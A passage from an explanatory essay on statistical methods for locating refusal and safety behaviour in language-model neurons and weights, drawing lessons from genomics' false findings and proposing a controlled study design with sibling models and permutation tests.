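These results show that being able to control a behavior from a certain place is weak evidence that the model normally produces it there, since an optimized edit can make a component do something it doesn't normally do. For the same reason, they don't show that truthfulness is everywhere in the network. Chen and colleagues' patching is less open to this objection, because it copies values from a real safety-tuned model instead of searching for the most effective ones. The pancreatic cancer study used fairer random controls, since every random starting set went through the same selection procedure as the real one.

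### Directions that amplify useful and harmful learning

Ranking components by how much they changed also has a counterpart for weights. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, took the difference between the aligned and base versions of each weight matrix and found the directions that account for most of it. A singular value decomposition writes the difference as

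$$\Delta_A = W_{\text{aligned}} - W_{\text{base}} = U\Sigma V^\top,$$

where the columns of *U* are directions in order of importance. If *U*ₖ contains the first *k* of them, then *P*ₖ = *U*ₖ*U*ₖᵀ keeps the part of any later change that lies in those directions and discards the rest.

If these directions were specific to safety, training the model to give harmful answers should depend on them more than training it to solve math problems does. Ponkshe and colleagues did both kinds of training in five models, kept only the part of each weight change that lay in the main directions, and measured the effect. Controls used *k* random columns of the same *U* or the main directions of a random matrix.

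The main directions did not contain a larger share of the weight changes than the random directions, but their share increased both math accuracy and harmfulness more. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training has a strong effect in these directions. They found the same pattern when they replaced the aligned model with one tuned only for safety.

They also trained models on math problems mixed with 20% harmful examples and then removed the part of the resulting change that lay in the main directions. Harmfulness fell at about the same rate as when they removed random directions, but math accuracy fell faster. A developer who used these directions as a safety filter would lose useful learning without a corresponding gain in safety.

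This is strong evidence against the largest weight changes being specific to safety, but weaker evidence against the existence of any safety direction. Even the smallest set tested, 1% of the directions, contains about 40 in a matrix 4,096 wide, so a single direction for refusal could be among them without determining the result. The findings therefore don't contradict those of Arditi and colleagues, who selected one direction by its effect on refusal.

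### Different neurons with the same effect

Two methods can select different neurons and still both pass a causal test. *Faithfulness to Refusal* tested this by inducing refusals rather than removing them. It defined a neuron as one row of a weight matrix and used attribution methods to find neurons that promote compliance with harmful requests more than with similar harmless ones. It then disabled those neurons. To test layer-wise relevance propagation, one of the two main methods, it compared the neurons selected in Llama-3.1-8B with three random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer.

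| Topic of harmful request | Refusals, selected neurons disabled | Average of three random sets | Highest random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81% | 27% | 39% |
| Crime | 93% | 26% | 36% |
| Adult content | 50% | 4% | 8% |
| Medical | 77% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Legal | 56% | 0.5% | 1.4% |

The researchers tried at least 36 settings for each combination of model, method and topic, and reported the one with the most refusals among those that met limits on side effects. This is a mild form of double dipping, because if 36 settings were equally good, choosing the best on 500 prompts would raise the refusal rate by only about four points, while the gaps in the table are at least 46 points. A purely random selection of components, with its own search over the settings, reached at most 38%.

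The second method, integrated gradients, also induced refusals, but its top 1% of neurons had an intersection over union of only 3% to 6% with the first method's, which means the two lists shared about 6% to 11% of their entries. Neither list can therefore be the only set of neurons that controls refusal. The paper explicitly does not claim that the neurons it found are necessary or unique.

It does describe the selected neurons as "specific", but only in the sense that random neurons from the same layers don't have the same effect. The neurons do poorly by the stricter standard in the table at the start of this section. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals of difficult harmless questions rose from 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on math problems fell by 22 to 34 points for the hate and crime edits, and to about zero for the medical and legal ones.

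### Redundancy and effects that do not add

Several sets of neurons can each be sufficient for refusal although none is necessary. Suppose a network refuses when a signal exceeds a threshold, and three sets of neurons each add 1 to the signal. If the threshold is 0.5, any one set is sufficient, so the network still refuses when the other two are disabled. If the threshold is 2.5, disabling any one set prevents refusal. Each set contributes the same amount in both cases, so whether it is necessary or sufficient also depends on the rest of the network.

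Zong and colleagues' second pair of models resembles the high threshold. Its safety-tuned model is a further-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. On TwinPrompt, transplanting eight MLP blocks one at a time caused three refusals in total, but transplanting all eight together caused refusals on 21 of 30 prompts. Someone who tested only single blocks would have concluded that the MLP layers have little effect on refusals.

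Zong and colleagues describe the effects in the RealSafe pair as non-additive too, but the evidence there is weaker. If each block caused refusals independently, the single-block results would predict about 18, 13 and 25 refusals for the full transplant on the three prompt sets. The actual counts were 19, 17 and 27. They also found that adding the last block sometimes reduced refusals, for example from 24 to 19 on TwinPrompt. On the 100 new prompts, refusals fell from 64 to 61, which is well within chance.

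Removing components one at a time can be just as misleading. In a small model that Xu trained to recall a code word, disabling four attention heads together reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. Disabling them one at a time reduced it to 83%, 81%, 77% and 60%. These separate losses add up to about half of the 69 points lost by disabling all four together.

Such a result can come from redundancy, in which several components do the same job all the time, or from compensation, in which a component becomes more active only after another fails. Recording the remaining components' activity during the removal would help distinguish the two. In either case, a necessity test on single neurons will miss neurons that matter, and low scores for every neuron don't show that refusal has no location.

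In *SafeEvo*, Yu and colleagues also report redundancy. When they repeated their search several times on one version of Llama-3-8B, the resulting sets overlapped by 26% on average. If that figure is an intersection over union and the sets are equally large, two sets share about 41% of their neurons on average. They report that each set can produce refusals on its own. However, the search used only harmful requests, so it could equally well have selected a set that makes the model refuse everything.

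Disabling one set left almost no refusals in any of the three models, so the sets also can't all be complete backups for one another. The shared neurons may be essential to every set, or disabling one set may also damage what the others need. Disabling the shared and unshared neurons separately would help distinguish these explanations.

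## What genomics changed after its false findings, and a study design for model comparisons

Geneticists now routinely use the controls that many localization studies lack. They adopted these controls after years of false findings, some of which affected patients' treatment.

### Candidate genes for depression

In the 1990s, reading DNA was expensive, so psychiatric geneticists tested a few genes that seemed biologically plausible. Many antidepressants act on serotonin, so a gene that helps cells reabsorb serotonin became the most studied candidate. By 2013, according to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes, a literature search returned more than 1,500 articles, and few groups agreed with each other.

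Most samples were far too small. In 103 studies from 2000 to 2009 that looked for genes whose effect depends on a person's circumstances, the median sample was 345 people. The strongest DNA variant in a later study of about 480,000 people changed the odds of depression by only 4.4%. Detecting an effect that size at p < 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 34,100 people. Even so, 96% of the first reports among the 103 studies were statistically significant, compared with 27% of the replication attempts.

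In 2019, geneticists tested the 18 genes most studied for links to depression in samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people, using an analysis plan registered in advance. They chose a lenient threshold of 0.05/16, or about 0.003, because earlier studies had concentrated on 16 DNA variants in these genes. With eight measures of depression and five kinds of adversity, they ran roughly 640 tests and could expect about two to pass by chance. One passed, with a tiny effect. The 18 genes as a group were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes.

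Supporters of candidate genes had argued that large studies measure depression too crudely. The geneticists therefore simulated data in which half of the diagnoses and half of the reported traumas were set by coin toss. Their test would still have found almost every effect that a study of 1,000 people had at least a 50% chance of detecting.

Genes do influence depression, but through many small effects. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) compared 688,808 people with depression and 4.4 million without, and found the associations at 635 places in the genome. Scores that combine many variants explained at most 5.8% of the variation in people's liability to depression. Choosing genes because they seemed plausible was a poor way to find effects this small and scattered. It may work just as poorly for neurons if safety training works through small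 changes in many of them. A neuron that responds to the word "bomb" is a plausible candidate in the same way the serotonin gene was.

### Analyses that nobody could repeat

Other findings failed at an earlier stage, because analysts could not reproduce the published numbers from the published data. In *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis, Allison and colleagues, 2009), two teams of analysts tried to rebuild one table or figure from each of 18 *Nature Genetics* articles. They reproduced two analyses fully and six partly, and could not reproduce the other ten, mainly because data were missing. Reproducing a result from its original data is a lower standard than replication, which requires new data.

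The most harmful case began in 2006, when Anil Potti and colleagues at Duke University reported that gene activity could predict which cancer drugs would help a patient. Their method resembled a sibling comparison. They compared the laboratory cell lines most sensitive to a drug with those most resistant to it, selected the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and used those genes to classify patients' tumors.

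In *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines*, Baggerly and Coombes (2009) reconstructed what the Duke team must have done. For the drug cisplatin, the published gene list was off by one row, so it named the neighbor of each gene actually used. After correcting the shift, they could match 41 of the 45 entries. The other four were the DNA repair genes that the Duke team had highlighted as biologically meaningful. The software had not selected these four from the data, and two were not on the type of chip that produced the measurements.

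Baggerly and Coombes also found reversed labels. In the data for doxorubicin, also called adriamycin, a cell line named "adriamycin resistant" was labeled sensitive. Only 84 of the 122 test samples for this drug were distinct, and some were labeled sensitive in one place and resistant in another. In a later study of drug combinations, samples from different treatment groups were measured on different dates, so treatment effects could not be separated from batch effects. For its best single prediction, the study reported an AUC of 0.943, which is the probability that the test ranks a random patient who responded above one who did not. Baggerly and Coombes's closest reconstruction gave 0.348, worse than guessing. When they followed the general approach without the errors, its predictions were no better than chance.

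By then Duke was already using the tests to choose treatments in three clinical trials, which enrolled 127 patients according to the Institute of Medicine's *Evolution of Translational Omics* (2012). Duke ended the trials in late 2010 and early 2011, and the main papers were retracted. The Institute of Medicine criticized the team for evaluating prediction models before they were final. For example, the team had used different cutoffs for breast and ovarian tumors. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2015) announced a finding of misconduct against Potti. He neither admitted nor denied guilt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Patients, Researchers Demand Further Prosecution in Duke Case* (2015).

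The simpler mistakes are just as easy to make with language models. Widely used software returns a model's layer outputs as a list that starts with the input embeddings, so entry 12 belongs to the layer that many researchers call layer 11. A change score that squares the differences stays the same if someone swaps the two models, so the ranking can't reveal reversed labels. The four DNA repair genes show that results can have a plausible interpretation despite such mistakes.

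### The genome-wide threshold

When reading DNA became cheap, geneticists stopped choosing candidates and tested variants across the whole genome. They adopted a common threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* attributes to Neil Risch and Kathleen Merikangas. *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans* (Dudbridge and Gusnanto, 2008) traces the figure to an assumed 100,000 genes with five variants each. Testing both versions of every variant gives a million tests, and 0.05 divided by a million is 5 × 10⁻⁸. Humans have far fewer genes than assumed, but in 2008 Dudbridge and Gusnanto knew of no reported association that met this threshold and had turned out to be false.

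They checked the threshold with DNA from 2,989 British people. They labeled a random half as patients, tested about 359,000 variants, and repeated this 10,000 times. In 5% of the repetitions, the smallest p-value was below 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. They extrapolated this to a complete set of variants and got a threshold of 7.2 × 10⁻⁸, close to the conventional value.

The extrapolation matters because of a problem with counting only the tests that a study ran. Suppose a geneticist picks one variant at random and gets a p-value of 0.05. With one test there is nothing to correct for, but the finding is almost certainly false, because hardly any variants affect a given disease. What matters is the odds that the finding is true:

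$$\text{odds after the test} = \text{odds before the test} \times \frac{\text{power}}{\alpha}.$$

With a power of 0.8 and α = 0.05, a significant result multiplies the odds that a neuron contributes to refusal by 16. If 1,000 of the 352,256 MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B contribute, the odds for a random neuron are 1 to 351 before the test and about 1 to 22 after a significant result. Testing only one layer reduces the number of tests but doesn't change these odds, so it doesn't justify a lenient threshold unless there is independent evidence that the layer contains more of these neurons than other layers do.

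Each language model needs its own threshold because models differ in how many components they have and how those components are correlated. Geneticists can share one threshold because people have the same genome, with similar correlations between neighboring variants within a population.

### Replication in new groups of people

Geneticists also began to expect each finding to be confirmed in a second group of participants, so they had to agree on what counts as confirmation. *What constitutes replication of a genotype–phenotype association*, the report of a US working group, describes a suspected schizophrenia gene whose follow-up studies had not consistently tested the same variants. The group's criteria, listed in a presentation by the US genome institute NHGRI, include a large enough sample, a similar population, the same gene and variant, and an effect in the same direction.

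The new standards seem to have worked. O’Sullivan and Ioannidis (2021), in *Reproducibility in the UK biobank of genome-wide significant signals*, checked 6,289 variants that had passed the threshold in earlier studies against later studies of UK Biobank, a database of about 500,000 volunteers. Of these, 85.0% passed the same threshold again with an effect in the same direction. The rate was 94.8% for measured traits such as blood pressure and 58.1% for diagnoses such as asthma. Of the variants that had only just passed the first time, 72% replicated, compared with 94% of those with a p-value below 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

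The 85% counts variants rather than separate discoveries, since people tend to inherit neighboring variants together. Some of the failures may also be real effects that missed a very strict threshold the second time. *Is Replication the Gold Standard for Validating Genome-Wide Association Findings?* argues that this will happen often, even in large, well-designed studies. Among the diagnosis variants that did replicate, effects were 18% smaller in the second study, as expected if the first study had selected variants partly because chance errors inflated their effects.

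Replication doesn't catch an error that both studies share, such as the flawed instructions behind Chang and colleagues' "harm direction".

### Advantages and limits of language models as subjects

Language models are easier to study than people in several ways. Researchers can decide which copy of a model gets safety training, so they can avoid the overlap between group and batch that ruined some gene studies. They can rerun the same weights on the same prompts and get almost identical activations. They can also replace the activity of any component and observe the effect on behavior, which geneticists mostly can't do in people. Sharing data is simple too, because there are no patients to protect. For a model tuned with (IA)³, the multipliers of all 352,256 MLP neurons fit in a file of about 0.7 megabytes.

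The analogy with genomics doesn't extend to the units being studied. A gene is the same gene in every participant, so a second study can test exactly what the first one reported. Separately pretrained models share no numbering of neurons, so there is no equivalent across model families of testing the same variant of the same gene. Researchers haven't agreed on which unit to use even within one model.

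Redundancy is a further difficulty. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations can fit a network equally well. In *underspecification*, the measurements are too weak to choose between substantively different explanations. The remedy is to allow only simpler explanations. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behavior, so there is no single correct list of neurons for a larger sample to reveal. Researchers then need more specific interventions, such as disabling two mechanisms separately and together. They should also specify in advance the interventions whose effects their explanation is meant to predict.

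### A worked design

The design below combines these remedies with the controls from earlier sections. It tests the claim that, in one base model, training on safety data changes how certain neurons respond to harmful requests, and that refusal depends on those neurons.

1. **Models.** The researchers start from one instruction-tuned version of the base model. They train five safety-tuned siblings and five control siblings, each with a new seed, using the same recipe and the same number of examples. The control data match the safety data in language, length and format. One extra sibling of each kind serves as a pilot pair, which the researchers use only for making choices.
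2. **Check of the software.** They copy a model, raise the activation of one known neuron by 50%, and compare the copy with the original. The analysis should report that neuron in the right layer and with the right sign. This catches Duke's two simplest errors.
3. **Prompts.** One set of harmful and harmless prompts is for selecting neurons, and another set from different sources is for testing them. The harmless prompts include both ordinary questions and questions that only sound dangerous. All models read the same text.
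4. **Score.** For each neuron, the researchers compute how much more the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts has grown in the safety-tuned siblings than in the control siblings.
5. **Minimum effect.** They fix the smallest change worth reporting before they score the ten main models.
6. **Intervention.** In each safety-tuned sibling, they replace the selected neurons' activations with those of a control sibling and measure refusals. They do the same with 99 random sets that match the selected set in size, layers and activation scale. They repeat the experiment in the other direction, from the safety-tuned to the control siblings, and also measure general ability and refusals of harmless questions.
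7. **Replication.** They repeat the whole procedure in a second model family.

The score in step 4 is an interaction, because it measures whether the effect of harmful content depends on the kind of training. Let *h* and *b* be the average activations of neuron *i* in model *s* on harmful and harmless prompts, after dividing by the layer's typical activation size in that model. Let *u* be the neuron's standard deviation on ordinary text in the starting model, and *c* a small constant that keeps nearly silent neurons from getting huge scores. Then

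$$D_{is} = \frac{h_{is} - b_{is}}{u_i + c}, \qquad I_i = \bar{D}_i^{\,\text{safety}} - \bar{D}_i^{\,\text{control}},$$

where the bars are averages over the five siblings of each kind. If the contrast averages 1.3 in the safety-tuned siblings and 0.8 in the control siblings, the interaction is 0.5. With a minimum effect τ of 0.2, the null hypothesis is that the true interaction lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

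Choosing τ is the least certain step, and the pilot pair can help with it. Researchers can shift groups of neurons by increasing amounts and note the smallest shift that measurably changes refusals. That shift will depend on group size, so they should report how the list changes with a lower and a higher τ.

For the second family, the researchers have to define success without matching individual neurons. They could require that the new set's effect on refusal be larger than that of at least 95 of its 99 random sets and at least half as large as the effect in the first family. They could also predict the approximate depth of the layers. Two families provide only two base models, so success in both is weak evidence about models in general.

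Including the pilot pairs, the design requires 12 training runs per family, or 24 in total, which seems feasible for small models and light tuning methods. With 200 test prompts, replacing activations in the five safety-tuned siblings requires generating 5 × 100 × 200 = 100,000 answers per family, and the other direction requires another 100,000.

### What five seeds per group can show

The number of seeds limits this design more than computing time does. An exact permutation test compares the real grouping of the ten models with all 252 ways of dividing them into two groups of five. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore 2/252, or 0.0079, however many prompts the researchers use. The memory study had the same kind of limit because it used eleven mice.

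For Benjamini–Hochberg to report anything among *m* neurons, at least *k* of them must reach this minimum, where

$$k \ge \frac{m}{0.05} \times \frac{2}{252}.$$

With 352,256 neurons, *k* is 55,914. The last column of the table shows how many neurons would reach the minimum by chance if safety data had no effect on any of them.

| Siblings per group | Smallest p-value | Neurons needed at the minimum | Expected there by chance |
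|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0079 | 55,914 | 2,796 |
| 6 | 0.0022 | 15,250 | 762 |
| 8 | 0.00016 | 1,095 | 55 |
| 10 | 0.000011 | 77 | 4 |
| 14 | 0.00000005 | 1 | 0.02 |

With five siblings per group, this test yields either no list or a list of at least 55,914 neurons, about 16% of the total, so it can't support a claim about a few hundred. With ten per group, the list can be as short as 77 neurons, but each family then needs 22 training runs, including the pilot pair. A single neuron could pass on its own only with at least 14 siblings per group.

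The minimum effect makes passing even harder. Before shuffling, the researchers must move each neuron's values in the safety-tuned siblings by τ toward those in the control siblings. This adds the assumption that safety data shift a neuron by about the same amount in every run.

### Three ways to manage with fewer seeds

**Moderated tests.** The moderated t-statistic estimates each neuron's variability partly from all the other neurons. With five siblings per group, an ordinary t-statistic has to reach about 17 to pass the Bonferroni threshold. If the other neurons' data add the equivalent of 20 degrees of freedom, a moderated one has to reach only about 7. The true effect that gives a neuron a roughly even chance of passing then falls from almost 11 to 4.4 times the standard deviation between seeds.

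This assumes that differences between seeds follow a Gaussian curve far into the tails, which ten models are too few to confirm. It also assumes that the neurons' variances are similar enough to pool, which is more reasonable after the scaling in step 4. Researchers can avoid the Gaussian assumption by using the moderated statistic in the permutation test that records the largest value in the network, regrouping the ten models instead of swapping activations prompt by prompt. The limit of 55,914 does not apply because this test compares all neurons with one set of maxima. The test is conservative when many neurons really differ, since 50 of the 252 groupings exchange only one model from each group and so retain much of the real effect.

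Testing fewer neurons makes it easier for a candidate to pass the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, but it doesn't make any candidate more likely to be relevant. With 100 neurons, 16 must reach the minimum p-value of 0.0079 to pass. With six, one is enough. But if 1,000 neurons in the network matter, the six candidates are chosen at random, and the test has 80% power, a neuron that passes at 0.0079 has only a 22% chance of being one of the 1,000. If one candidate in ten is relevant, the chance rises to 92%.

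The method therefore depends on how good the candidates are, and any neuron missing from the list goes untested. Relying on candidates went badly in psychiatric genetics, and *Major Depressive Disorder* recounts that a panel of the US National Institute of Mental Health recommended abandoning candidate-gene studies in favor of large, unbiased ones. Candidates from a pilot pair have a better basis than those chosen for their plausible meaning, because they come from data on the same kind of training, but any bias in the score still affects which neurons are selected.

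**Testing whole sets.** The researchers can choose a set of neurons using the pilot pair, fix the expected direction of each neuron's change, and test the set's average interaction in the ten main models. Because this is a single test, a p-value of 0.0079 is sufficient. Four siblings per group would also be enough, with a minimum p-value of 0.029, but three would not, with a minimum of 0.1.

If safety data change most neurons a little, almost any large set of neurons will show a change that differs from zero. The 2019 depression study avoided this problem by comparing its 18 genes with all other genes, and a model comparison can avoid it by comparing the chosen set with the matched random sets. A significant result still doesn't show which neurons in the set matter, which is also true of Chen and colleagues' patching test.

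With five seeds per group, testing sets is probably the best choice for the main result because it adds the fewest assumptions. The researchers can also narrow down the location somewhat by testing several sets, such as the selected neurons in each of six successive blocks of layers. A Bonferroni correction allows up to six sets, since 0.05/6 is slightly more than 0.0079. Individual neurons from the moderated test can serve as candidates for a later study with new seeds.
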